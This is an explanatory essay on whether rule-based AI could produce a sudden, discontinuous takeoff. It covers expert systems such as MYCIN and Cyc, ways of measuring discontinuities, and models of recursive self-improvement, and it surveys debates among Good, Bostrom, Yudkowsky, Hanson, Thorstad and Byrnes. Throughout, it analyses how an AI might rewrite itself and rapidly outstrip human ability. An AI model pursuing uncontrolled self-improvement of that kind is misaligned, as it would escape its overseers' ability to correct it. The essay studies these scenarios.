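# Whether symbolic or rule-based AI could produce a discontinuous takeoff

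## What rule-based AI is, and what would count as a discontinuous takeoff

Symbolic AI, or rule-based AI, works on explicit symbols, rules and programs with a stated meaning. It dominated the first decades of AI research and is now often called "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The takeoff is discontinuous if it includes a sudden step worth many years of earlier progress. Some writers have argued that a rule-based program could produce such a step, because a few missing ideas about intelligence might be enough to let it rewrite itself and improve very fast. Others think that such programs lack a large body of ordinary knowledge rather than a few ideas, or that large rule systems are too opaque and fragile to improve radically.

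### Rules, facts and conclusions

A rule-based program has two main parts. The knowledge base is the store of facts and rules that the program reasons over. The inference engine applies the rules to the facts to reach conclusions. Suppose someone writes a program to advise the owners of houseplants and gives it four rules:

1. If the leaves are yellow and the soil is wet, then the plant has had too much water.
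2. If the plant has had too much water, then its roots may rot.
3. If the roots may rot, then the owner should repot the plant in dry soil.
4. If the leaves are yellow and the soil is dry, then the owner should water the plant.

An owner types in that the leaves are yellow and the soil is wet. The inference engine compares these facts with the "if" part of every rule. Only rule 1 matches, so the engine adds the fact that the plant has had too much water. This matches rule 2, which adds the fact that the roots may rot. That fact matches rule 3, which produces the advice to repot the plant. Rule 4 never matches.

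Engineers call this forward chaining, because the reasoning runs from the data to a conclusion. An engine can also chain backward. It starts from the question of whether to repot the plant, finds that rule 3 would answer it, works back through rules 2 and 1, and only then prompts the owner for information about the leaves and the soil. MYCIN, a program Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics, mostly used backward chaining.

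*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (1984) explains that MYCIN's builders wanted to keep the medical rules separate from the inference procedures so that they could change a rule and test the result at once. They also chose LISP, a programming language that makes no distinction between programs and data. A rule in LISP can run as part of a program, and another part of the same program can examine and edit it. This matters for the arguments about takeoff because a program that can edit its own rules can at least try to improve them.

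The houseplant program can also produce wrong advice. If a plant has yellow leaves because it stands in the dark, and its soil happens to be wet, the owner will get advice to repot it. Somebody has to notice the error and add a condition about light to rule 1, because the program contains only what its author put there about light or what a leaf is.

### Heuristics and search

In the houseplant example, the engine never has to choose between paths. Harder problems offer many possible steps at each point, and the program has to search among them. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, put search at the centre of their account of intelligence. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they described stating a problem as giving a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. Take the equation 5X + 3 = 2X + 15. A crude generator would produce one number after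 another to be tested. A better one removes the differences between the equation and the form of a solution, "X = some number". It subtracts 2X from both sides, subtracts 3, then divides by 3, and reaches X = 4 without generating any wrong candidates.

If each step of a search offers B options, a search D steps deep has B^D possible paths, so ten options at each of six steps make a million paths. Newell and Simon noted that some chess programs of their day searched a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred.

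A heuristic is a rule of thumb that guides a search without guaranteeing success. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* gives the example of a safe with three dials. If each dial has a hundred numbers, trying all million combinations is certain to open the safe. Listening for the tumblers to drop might not work, but someone who can hear each tumbler separately needs to try at most three hundred positions. This one heuristic cuts the work by a factor of more than three thousand, which gives some intuitive appeal to the idea that a single insight could lead to a great deal of progress.

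Newell and Simon proposed that a system which stores and manipulates symbols "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". If they were right that such a system is sufficient, then a rule-based AI of human ability is possible, given enough size and the right organisation. How suddenly it might arrive is a separate question. They did not expect one discovery to explain everything, and they denied that there is any single "intelligence principle".

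### Learned systems

A learned system, such as a neural network, behaves according to numerical weights set during training. The makers of a learned houseplant adviser would collect thousands of photographs of sick plants, with notes on what cured each one. Training would then gradually adjust the weights until the system's outputs agreed with the notes. Nobody would write rule 1, and it would not appear as a sentence anywhere in the finished system. If the adviser gave wrong advice about plants in the dark, its makers would usually add more examples and train it again.

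The difference affects how a system could improve itself. A rule-based program can change a rule whose meaning is explicit. A learned system has millions or billions of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own, but training is a general procedure for changing all of them at once.

### How writers define the speed of takeoff

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

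Other writers use the same words for different things, and *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects about a dozen usages. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Such a takeoff can still end with an economy that doubles every year. The economist Robin Hanson is often placed on the "slow" side because he rejected the idea of one AI project outstripping the rest of the world, but he has also argued that AI could make the world economy double in a matter of months.

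The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes avoiding this confusion by dropping the word "slow" and speaking of "smooth" and "sharp" takeoffs. The complaint is fair, because whether a takeoff is discontinuous depends on how it compares with the earlier rate of progress, not on how long it lasts.

### Measuring a discontinuity

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has worked out a way to make that comparison. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what people would have expected by extending the past trend, and expresses its size in years. The calculation, which AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out, divides the size of the jump by the earlier yearly gain and then takes off the years that actually went by:

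Size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier gain per year − years since the last value

Suppose the best program solves 52 of a fixed set of mathematical problems, after a long period in which the record rose by 3 problems a year. Two years later, a new program solves 112. The jump of 60 problems equals 20 years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the two years that passed leaves an 18-year discontinuity. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial at ten years and large at a hundred, so this one would be substantial but not large. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a field that makes no progress for a century and then returns to its old trend in one step shows no discontinuity.

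The size of a discontinuity depends heavily on which curve the researcher fits to the earlier points. Suppose the record was 25 eight years ago, 50 four years ago and 100 today, and that next year a program scores 800. On a straight line, the record rose by about 9.4 points a year, so the 700-point jump equals about 75 years of past progress. Subtracting the one year it took gives a discontinuity of about 74 years. On a curve that doubles every four years, going from 100 to 800 takes three doublings, or 12 years, so the discontinuity is 11 years.

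Real data have the same problem. AI Impacts put the steamship *Great Eastern* about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, in which the growth rate keeps rising. The group therefore also judges whether a jump departs clearly from a well-established trend, and calls it "robust" if so. Careful people could disagree about that judgement.

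AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) leaves out measures that start from zero, because any such measure makes an infinite leap the first time it rises. The number of programs that can usefully rewrite themselves would make this kind of leap when the first one appeared. To matter, that program would also have to show up in a broader measure with an existing history, such as the amount of research a given sum of money buys.

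### Three claims that can come apart

Recursive self-improvement happens when a system improves itself in ways that also make it better at further improvement. The best-known takeoff stories combine it with speed and discontinuity, so that an AI begins to improve itself, breaks with all earlier trends and is far beyond human ability within days. Each of the three can happen without the other two. To see this, suppose a single score measures AI ability, and 300 points separate human ability from "far beyond".

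A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous or driven by AI. If human engineers have been adding 100 points a month for years with no help from AI, they will cross a 300-point gap in three months without departing from the trend.

Now suppose that the field gains 1 point a year until somebody has an idea that adds 30 points in a single year, after which progress returns to 1 point a year. That is a 29-year discontinuity, but people did all the work, and the remaining 270 points still take 270 years. The first nuclear weapons are a historical example of a jump without self-improvement, since bombs played no part in designing later bombs. AI Impacts estimates that they were worth about seven thousand years of earlier progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive.

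Self-improvement can be slow and smooth. Suppose a program spends a year rewriting itself and becomes 10 per cent better. Each version is a better programmer than the last, but the remaining improvements are harder to find, so the second year brings 5 per cent, the third 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain levels off at about 21 per cent. If engineers had been improving the program by 10 per cent a year by hand, progress would slow after it took over. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* still counts a process as recursive self-improvement if its gains fizzle out.

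*Superintelligence 6* gives a more familiar example. If Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches, they save 0.05 per cent of their working time. This feedback brings their next improvement sooner, but by too little for anyone to notice.

Bostrom's model of takeoff helps show how the three claims are connected. The model says that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimisation power", the effort going into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it further. Recursive self-improvement adds the system's own effort to the optimisation power. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself. Growth then speeds up, unless the difficulty rises just as quickly.

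AI Impacts points out that even rapid growth of this kind is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the one before. A fast enough loop would still look much like one to people living through it. A discontinuity would need something more, such as a threshold below which a program's rewrites of itself eventually stop and above which each rewrite makes further ones possible. If a single idea could carry a program over that threshold, self-improvement could produce both speed and discontinuity. Much of the disagreement about rule-based AI is about whether such an idea exists.

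### Rules written by people and rules written by AI

The question arose because the early takeoff scenarios, from around the turn of the century, assumed that people would write an AI's code by hand. The process would begin with a "seed AI", a program less capable overall than its designers but built to understand and rewrite its own code. Missing insights were a natural concern on that assumption, because the program's abilities would come from ideas its programmers had managed to express in code, and no amount of computing power was guaranteed to make up for an idea they lacked.

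The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are learned, but they still have parts that a person can read. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern AI agent as a foundation model, meaning a large network with trained weights, inside a "scaffold" of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Such an agent can improve by retraining the network or by changing the scaffold, and scaffold changes are usually quicker to make and easier to undo. According to the paper, older self-modifying programs had to search enormous spaces of low-level code or raw weights. A system that works in ordinary language has far fewer possible changes to search.

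The original question is whether people could write a rule-based AI whose abilities jump. A second is whether learned AI systems could write one, since they can produce rules and programs much faster than any human team. The answers may well differ. Learned systems could remove much of the labour of writing down millions of facts and rules, which would help if that labour is the main obstacle. But writing the rules faster could make things worse if the trouble is that nobody can foresee what a change to a very large rule system will do.

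## The case that a few insights could be enough

The argument that a rule-based AI could suddenly become very powerful rests on five premises:

1. Intelligence has a compact core, meaning that a few principles do most of the work.
2. Researchers already have most of what they need, but lack one or more insights about that core.
3. A symbolic program can read and edit its own code, so it can turn whatever ability it has on itself.
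4. Existing computers are fast enough to run the right design.
5. The last insight carries the program past a threshold, beyond which each improvement makes others possible.

Several writers contributed to this argument over about sixty years. Most were thinking of AI in general rather than rule-based programs, and some would not have accepted every premise.

### Machines that improve machines

The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, guessed in a 1951 book review that machines would probably overtake people intellectually once they could do their own programming (quoted in Stafforini, *recursive self-improvement*). He gave the idea its classic form in 1965, when he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design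 better machines than people can. Its successors could do better still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

Good's argument starts from a machine that is already superhuman, so it gives no reason to expect the first such machine to arrive suddenly. It also leaves open how much better each generation would be than the last.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, came closer to the rule-based case in a 1966 passage reprinted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. He wrote that a program would need some understanding of how it solved problems, and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one, to improve itself substantially. He saw no reason why a machine could not have both. Programs at the time could only improve programs much simpler than themselves, he wrote, but once that changed "a rapid evolutionary process"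 would begin.

This is already a kind of threshold. Suppose a program has a complexity of 100, on some scale, and can only improve programs with a complexity of 30 or less. It can't improve itself until that limit rises to 100. Later researchers tried to meet both of Minsky's conditions. EURISKO, a program from around 1980, edited its own heuristics, and the Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help.

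*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a look back at the 2008 debate between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, notes that Yudkowsky was then aiming to build a seed AI. A seed AI might begin by finding a better heuristic for searching through possible changes to its code, then use that heuristic to look for the next change, and so on.

When Yudkowsky and Hanson debated again in 2011, Yudkowsky described a "brain in a box in a basement", a system that a small team could build with modest hardware and that could improve itself without much outside help. *Tracing the steps*, an account of that debate, objects that Yudkowsky conflated the algorithm that produces intelligence with the architecture of the finished brain. The objection matters for rule-based AI because a simple algorithm might produce a very complicated intelligent system. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked how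 one small project could out-innovate the rest of the world when everyone else is trying to innovate too.

### A compact core with a piece missing

AI Impacts lists some reasons to suspect that intelligence is conceptually simple. It evolved fairly quickly. Also, the kinds of thinking needed to play Go could conceivably be nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires, apart from some way to move between contexts. If intelligence is both simple and valuable, people might discover it in very few steps, each of them very valuable.

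People have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are rare. AI Impacts would find the argument compelling only if intelligence were unusually simple even compared with other inventions, and if very simple inventions caused discontinuities. It found no strong evidence for either.

*Superintelligence 6* summarises Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* that AI could become very easy to improve if researchers find one last key insight when much else is ready. A system might then go from below human ability to far above it without spending any time at the levels in between.

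Suppose that a system is only as capable as its weakest part, and that a score of 100 is human level. Its memory scores 400, its search 300 and its logic 250, but its ability to form new concepts scores 20, so the whole system scores 20. If somebody finds a way to raise concept formation to 350, the system's score becomes 250, since logic is now the weakest part. The system jumps from 20 to 250 without ever scoring 100, which is a discontinuity that involves no self-improvement. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses the image of a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone adds the last gear.

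One objection in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* is that a last insight of this sort seems rare on a large scale, and that the same story could be told about any project. The story also requires the other parts to have been built to a superhuman standard while the system as a whole was still poor. Engineers would normally use every easy source of improvement on the way to human level, leaving few for afterwards. This last objection applies less to rule-based AI, because computers had perfect recall, exact arithmetic and very fast search for other reasons, long before anybody could make a computer think like a person.

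In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that small ideas rarely have big effects without a lot of further work, and that this becomes more certain as more people search an area. Symbolic AI was the main approach in the field for decades, so researchers have had many chances to find the obvious single insights. But far more people and money have since gone into learned systems, so his argument applies less strongly to symbolic designs than to the neural networks he was discussing.

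### Access to its own code

People have never been able to redesign their brains. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) points out that farming, science and computers have all brought large gains, but nobody could use those gains to grow a larger brain or speed up their neurons. The paper compares the brain to a mass of undocumented code that surgeons can hardly read, let alone edit. A program is easier to copy, test and change, and a symbolic program also has the advantage that its parts have stated meanings.

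However, a program's ability to edit itself is enough only if its changes make it better at finding further changes. Yudkowsky and Hanson discussed the example of a compiler in their 2008 debate. A compiler translates code written by people into instructions for a machine, and some compilers also make the translated code run faster. Running such a compiler on its own source code might make it 50 per cent faster. But the new version makes exactly the same changes to programs as the old one, only sooner, so running it on itself again achieves nothing.

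Another objection comes from information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity of a program is the length of the shortest program that would reproduce it. If self-improvement means raising this number, then a deterministic program cut off from the world can improve only as fast as the logarithm of time, which is extremely slow. Yudkowsky replies that a program doesn't need to be isolated, or to improve in this sense, to invent powerful technology. That seems right, since a program can get much better at search without containing more information. But the objection shows that insight has limits. The houseplant adviser cannot work out what happens to plants in the dark, however well it rewrites itself, unless somebody tells it or it can observe plants.

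### How large the returns must be

Whether self-improvement continues or stops depends on how each gain compares with the one before. Suppose that the first rewrite of a program adds g points to its ability, and that every later rewrite adds r times as much as the previous one. The total is:

g + gr + gr² + gr³ + … = g/(1 − r), if r is below 1

If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. With r = 0.5, each gain is half the one before. If a program starts with a score of 100 and its first rewrite adds 20 per cent (20 points), later rewrites add 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. The gains total 20/(1 − 0.5) = 40 points, so the score approaches 140 but never passes it. If each percentage applies to the improved program instead of the original, the total gain is about 46 per cent, but the score still levels off.

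Small differences in r matter a great deal when r is near 1:

| r | Points gained after 10 rewrites | Points gained after 50 rewrites | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 130 | 199 | 200 |
| 1 | 200 | 1,000 | None |
| 1.1 | 319 | about 23,000 | None |

The philosopher David Chalmers calls a related idea the "proportionality thesis". In a version that Yudkowsky quotes, an increase in a system's intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design, which amounts to r being 1.

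Yudkowsky illustrates the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. Fermi had a control rod pulled out a little at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. After the last pull, it kept climbing and doubled every two minutes, because each neutron was now producing 1.0006 new ones on average. Crossing the threshold made the neutron level keep growing instead of levelling off, but did not make it jump.

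The reactor also shows that r alone does not determine speed. The reaction grew slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached a factor of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. This is why the argument depends on existing computers being good enough. A program that only has to edit its code can begin the next round at once, but one that needs better chips must wait for someone to build a factory.

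### Growth in continuous time

Bostrom's formula, in which growth equals effort divided by difficulty, leads to a second model:

dI/dt = cI^k

Here, I is the system's intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it grows, c is a constant and k measures how strongly intelligence feeds back into growth. Suppose all the effort comes from the system itself and is proportional to I. If the difficulty of further improvement stays constant, then k = 1. If the difficulty rises in proportion to the square root of I, then k = 0.5. If it falls in proportion to 1/I, then k = 2.

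Starting from I = 1, the solutions are:

- for k below or above 1, I = [1 + (1 − k)ct]^(1/(1 − k))
- for k = 1, I = e^(ct)

When k is below 1, growth continues for ever, but the percentage gain per year keeps falling. When k is 1, growth is exponential. When k is above 1, the formula reaches infinity at the time 1/((k − 1)c). No real system can do that, so some limit would have to stop it first. With c = 0.1 per year, the three cases look like this:

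| k | I after 1 year | I after 5 years | I after 9 years | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 612 years |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 69 years |
| 2 | 1.11 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 9.99 years |

After one year nobody could tell these systems apart, and after nine years one of them is about to explode.

### Where a jump could come from

Neither model produces a discontinuity on its own. If r stays at 1.1, each rewrite yields 1.1 times as much as the last, so someone who expected the previous gain to repeat would find the program a tenth of a rewrite ahead of schedule. The k = 2 curve is also smooth. Its doublings take 5 years, 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, and anyone who fitted the right curve could predict them all.

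A sudden change in r has a different effect. In the example with r = 0.5, the tenth rewrite adds only 0.04 points. If an insight then raises r to 1.1, the next rewrite still adds only about 0.04 points, and it takes 66 rewrites to reach one that adds 20 points again. At one rewrite a month, people can watch this recovery happen over five and a half years. At one an hour, it takes less than three days, and anybody who measured the program once a year would see an enormous jump.

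A change in k can have a more immediate effect. A system with k = 0.5 and I = 100 gains 1 point a year. If an insight changes k to 2 while c stays the same, the rate becomes 1,000 points a year. The system then reaches 200 in 18 days, which would have taken 83 years on its old curve. By AI Impacts' measure, the insight has caused a discontinuity of about 83 years.

*Superintelligence 6* describes another of Bostrom's ideas: a system that is easy to improve may overtake others that are hard to improve. This could cause a jump without any new insight at that moment. For example, an AI might use either its hand-written routines or a general reasoner, whichever scores higher. The routines start at 50 and gain a point a year, and the reasoner starts at 5 and doubles every year. The AI's yearly scores would be 50, 51, 52, 53, 80 and 160. The step from 53 to 80 equals 27 years of progress at the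 earlier rate, or a 26-year discontinuity after subtracting the year it took. But anyone who tested the reasoner separately would have expected the jump.

So the formulas are not enough to determine whether rule-based AI would produce a discontinuous takeoff. They do show that a critical insight would have to either abruptly raise the returns to self-improvement or fix a part that was holding back everything else.

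### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that returns to self-improvement are unlikely to stay high for long. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first and the rest are deeper and harder to fool. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to over forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of the research behind them fell by a factor of eighteen.

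Thorstad thinks that AI researchers would face the same problem as human ones, because ideas run out no matter who is looking for them. Even a small decline in the supply of ideas would add up over many rounds of self-improvement. He also expects bottlenecks. If a program can speed up nine-tenths of its work without limit, but not the remaining tenth, it can become at most ten times faster.

Thorstad is particularly sceptical of the case where k = 2. Bostrom supported it by assuming that AI systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months while the effort put into them stayed roughly constant. But the effort put into improving chips rose enormously, and intelligence has not grown as fast as chips have improved. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance.

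In 2013, Yudkowsky considered an extreme version of this objection, in which an AI that puts in an amount of work w gains only log(w). With base-ten logarithms, a million units of work produce a gain of 6. If the AI adds this gain to its effort and tries again, its 1,000,006 units produce a gain of 6.000003. Yudkowsky calls this outcome an "intelligence fizzle".

Yudkowsky's reply draws on human evolution. *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long to evolve into *Homo sapiens* as *Australopithecus* took to evolve into *Homo erectus*. If large gains in brainpower had required exponentially more selection, the later step should have taken far longer. Yudkowsky admits that this is a great oversimplification. AI Impacts adds that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, so humans' sudden success at them may not mean that intelligence itself improved suddenly.

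I think Thorstad's argument about sustained growth is stronger than Yudkowsky's, because Thorstad has measurements from several fields and Yudkowsky relies on one disputed comparison. But diminishing returns do not rule out a single large jump. Thorstad accepts that one software insight could produce superintelligence, though he objects that Bostrom gives no evidence that this is likely.

### An undiscovered way of learning

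Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a new version of the missing-insight argument in 2025. He thinks that large language models (LLMs), the learned systems behind chatbots, lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that their makers compensate with huge amounts of computing power and engineering.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex has about a hundred million similar units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. A genome of about 25,000 genes has to specify the whole brain as well as the rest of the body. The same brain design has produced farming, science and rockets, even though none of these helped anyone on the African savannah. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

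Byrnes expects someone to find it, probably within 5 to 25 years, and expects the takeoff to be sharp. Once AI of the new kind does anything impressive, he estimates that superintelligence will need no more than about 30 person-years of further research and will follow within two years. Training it might take no more than a few good graphics chips. Byrnes compares this takeoff to the progress of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, and very little more to get it far beyond that level.

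Byrnes's argument does not depend on AI improving itself. In Bostrom's terms, he expects the difficulty of further progress to be low all the way from the first impressive results to superintelligence. Self-improvement would only shorten a period he already expects to be short. He also challenges anyone who expects smooth progress to name the obstacle that would keep the new AI near human level for years once it got there.

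Some readers objected that the brain looks messier than an LLM, which makes it an odd example of simplicity. One noted that several rival network designs perform about as well as the standard one but no better, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the bottleneck might come from the approach these designs share, in which case a different approach could avoid it. A more sympathetic commenter gave a roughly 10 per cent chance that a breakthrough would take AI from a much lower level to very powerful within about a month.

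Byrnes also argued that LLMs learn mainly by imitating human text, so existing human knowledge sets a natural ceiling on their abilities. Another reader questioned this, because LLMs can also train on problems whose answers a computer can check, and this could teach them to solve problems that people cannot. LLMs that could pass the ceiling would be more likely to help find a simpler and more powerful algorithm, if one exists. Byrnes expected LLMs to remain ordinary research tools. In July 2026 he still argued that LLMs' gradual gains come largely from their dependence on data and computing power, and would not be typical of AI that learns like a brain.

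### What carries over to rules

Byrnes's core is a learning algorithm, not a set of rules, so his argument gives only limited support to rule-based AI. The size of the genome suggests that a short learning procedure exists, but not that an adult's knowledge is short, since most of that comes from experience. The closest symbolic equivalent would be a small program that acquires its own rules by observing the world. Nobody has shown that the brain stores what it learns as explicit rules, so the brain is not evidence that such a program is possible.

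The premise about missing insights is only a possibility for symbolic AI, because an unknown learning algorithm in the cortex gives no reason to think there is an unknown symbolic one too. Byrnes's hardware estimate doesn't apply to symbolic AI, because he based it on the computations he thinks the brain performs. A rule-based program might need less computing power than that, or vastly more if it has to search through too many combinations.

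The threshold is harder to reach with rules. A system like AlphaZero can pass human level by continuing to train. A rule-based program has no such training, so it would have to keep finding good rewrites, and r would have to stay at 1 or above for long enough. Byrnes's argument doesn't need this assumption, but the rule-based case does unless one insight is enough by itself.

Access to readable code is the only premise that favours rules over learned systems. The programmer George Hotz suggested in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023) that the crux of his disagreement with Yudkowsky was whether AIs will look like formal systems or like "inscrutable weight matrices". Hotz expected them always to look like weight matrices. The strongest systems of 2026 fit that expectation, although the code surrounding them is readable.

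Yudkowsky himself did not think that intelligence lies mainly in explicit symbols. In the 2008 debate he criticised Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, for seeming to assume that it does. Engelbart hoped that computers would make people better at thinking, and so better at designing computers. But cutting and pasting text only helps with the visible part of writing. If that part is a tenth of what Engelbart supposed, an expected gain of 20 per cent shrinks to 2 per cent, and this cycle of improvement soon dies out. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the word "apple". Anyone can see the word, but the processes that let people picture an apple upside down are hidden from them. A program that contains the symbol "apple" and a few rules about fruit has none of those processes, so its programmers would have to supply them or find a way for the program to acquire them.

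## The case that knowledge is what is missing, and the test of Cyc

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought that programs learned slowly because they contained so little knowledge. He came to this view in the early 1980s, after EURISKO, his program that rewrote its own heuristics, stopped making discoveries. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down the common sense that nearly everyone has but doesn't bother to state. He expected a kind of takeoff to begin once Cyc contained enough knowledge to learn for itself, though he did not expect a single insight to produce human-level AI.

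### The knowledge principle

In 1991, Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems (programs like MYCIN that apply specialists' rules), set out the knowledge principle. It holds that a system performs well mainly because of what it knows about its subject, including facts, concepts, methods and heuristics. On hard problems, it must also fall back on more general knowledge or on analogies with distant subjects, so a truly intelligent program would have to know a great deal about everything. They also argued that intelligence needs no sophisticated control structure that researchers have yet to discover, so if they were right, the critical insight doesn't exist.

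Their evidence came from the failures of expert systems. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) complained that large programs take too much labour to write, and that they fail on problems their builders did not foresee. Lenat liked to tell the story of a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles because he had described its reddish spots. The houseplant adviser would make the same kind of mistake with a plastic plant that had faded yellow leaves and a watered pot. Its author could add a rule about plastic, but the next owner might have painted the leaves. People don't need a separate rule for each case, because they know what plastic and paint are.

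Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, explains why he thought a program could not acquire the missing knowledge by reading. In "the box is in the pen", the pen is an enclosure for animals, and in "the pen is in the box", it is something to write with. A program needs to know the usual sizes of boxes and pens to tell which meaning is intended, so it would need common sense before it could get common sense from reading. Lenat thought that machine learning had the same problem, because "learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows". To get around this, he planned to have people enter about a million axioms by hand, which he called priming the pump.

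### Architecture and content

Robin Hanson defended Lenat in a 2008 blog post, "I Heart Cyc", which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints with Yudkowsky's replies. The two men were arguing about how much architecture, the general design by which a mind thinks, matters compared with content, the particular things it knows. Hanson agreed with Lenat that researchers overrate architecture. If they do, he wrote, a takeoff that starts with a new architecture is less plausible.

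A better architecture could improve everything a mind does at once, while most knowledge helps with only one thing. Suppose a program's work draws equally on a thousand areas of knowledge. A discovery that doubles its performance in one area raises its overall performance by 0.1 per cent. Doubling overall performance takes a thousand such discoveries, and many different people are likely to make them.

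Hanson compared minds to cities. The land around New York was worth trillions of dollars, mainly because of how people had organised the city, and nobody fully understands why it works so well. Yet no one fears that a genius will discover the theory of cities and use it to build one that takes over the world. Cities work because people have got many details right. Hanson expected minds to improve gradually, as cities do, because their parts depend on each other too closely for anyone to redesign a mind from scratch.

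Hanson's example was Engelbart, who had the key ideas about computer tools long before most people. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the tools never made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that traveling to the future to see modern computers would have helped Engelbart much. Useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which come from a large community of builders and users.

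Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzee brains are built much like human ones, yet humans have completely outcompeted chimpanzees, which suggests that a modest change in design can matter enormously. Hanson attributed humans' success to culture. Language let humans pass on what they had learned, so each generation started with more than the last. Culture brings only minor benefits until there is enough to support it, which could explain why humans pulled ahead so abruptly without a great improvement in how they think.

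Yudkowsky made probably his best point against the content view in 2011, when he argued that Hanson has to show both that a mind needs a lot of content and that there is no "master trick" for acquiring it quickly. Yudkowsky thought learning was one such trick and science was another. Hanson replied that science had needed a large enough community of people communicating with each other, and no change to their brains. That may be true of science, but it leaves open whether a program could have a much faster way to learn.

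### Whether Cyc contained any knowledge

Yudkowsky also argued that most of what Lenat's team was entering was not knowledge. As a test, he proposed replacing every English name in a program with a meaningless code and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997, would play exactly as well as before. Cyc might still be able to count and check some simple axioms, but he thought the rest would turn out to be empty. He compared Cyc to a chimpanzee trained to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France".

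Hanson objected that people would fail the test too, because you could no longer hold a conversation if someone replaced every word you heard or spoke with a random one. One reader of his post offered a more careful defence. The statement "G1 is on G2" could mean that a cat is on a mat, or almost anything else. But if the knowledge base also includes statements that G1 has slit pupils, hunts mice and purrs, few interpretations remain, and with enough statements only one might fit.

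This reply is partly right, because someone who already knew about cats could work out what G1 stood for from the relations among the symbols. But "slit pupils" and "purrs" are also codes inside the program, and, as with the symbol "apple", nothing connects them to the sight or sound of the real thing.

### How Cyc works

Cyc's knowledge base consists of assertions in CycL, a language based on formal logic. Lecture slides by Witbrock, a senior figure at Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, include this assertion:

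(#$isa #$BillClinton #$MaleHuman)

It means that Bill Clinton belongs to the category of male humans. Another kind of assertion puts a category inside a larger one:

(#$genls #$MaleHuman #$Human)

Anything that belongs to a category also belongs to every larger category that contains it. From these two assertions, the inference engine can therefore conclude:

(#$isa #$BillClinton #$Human)

If the knowledge base also contains a rule that humans are mortal, the system can infer that Bill Clinton is mortal. Each step is trivial, but the system's power was supposed to come from combining millions of assertions.

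Most of Cyc's assertions are true only by default. One of Lenat's examples is that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. But you can see a heart during heart surgery, and you can't see noses in total darkness. Cyc handles such exceptions by placing each assertion in one or more contexts, which have their own assumptions, such as whether there is enough light. A context can be fictional, so vampires can exist in one context and not in another.

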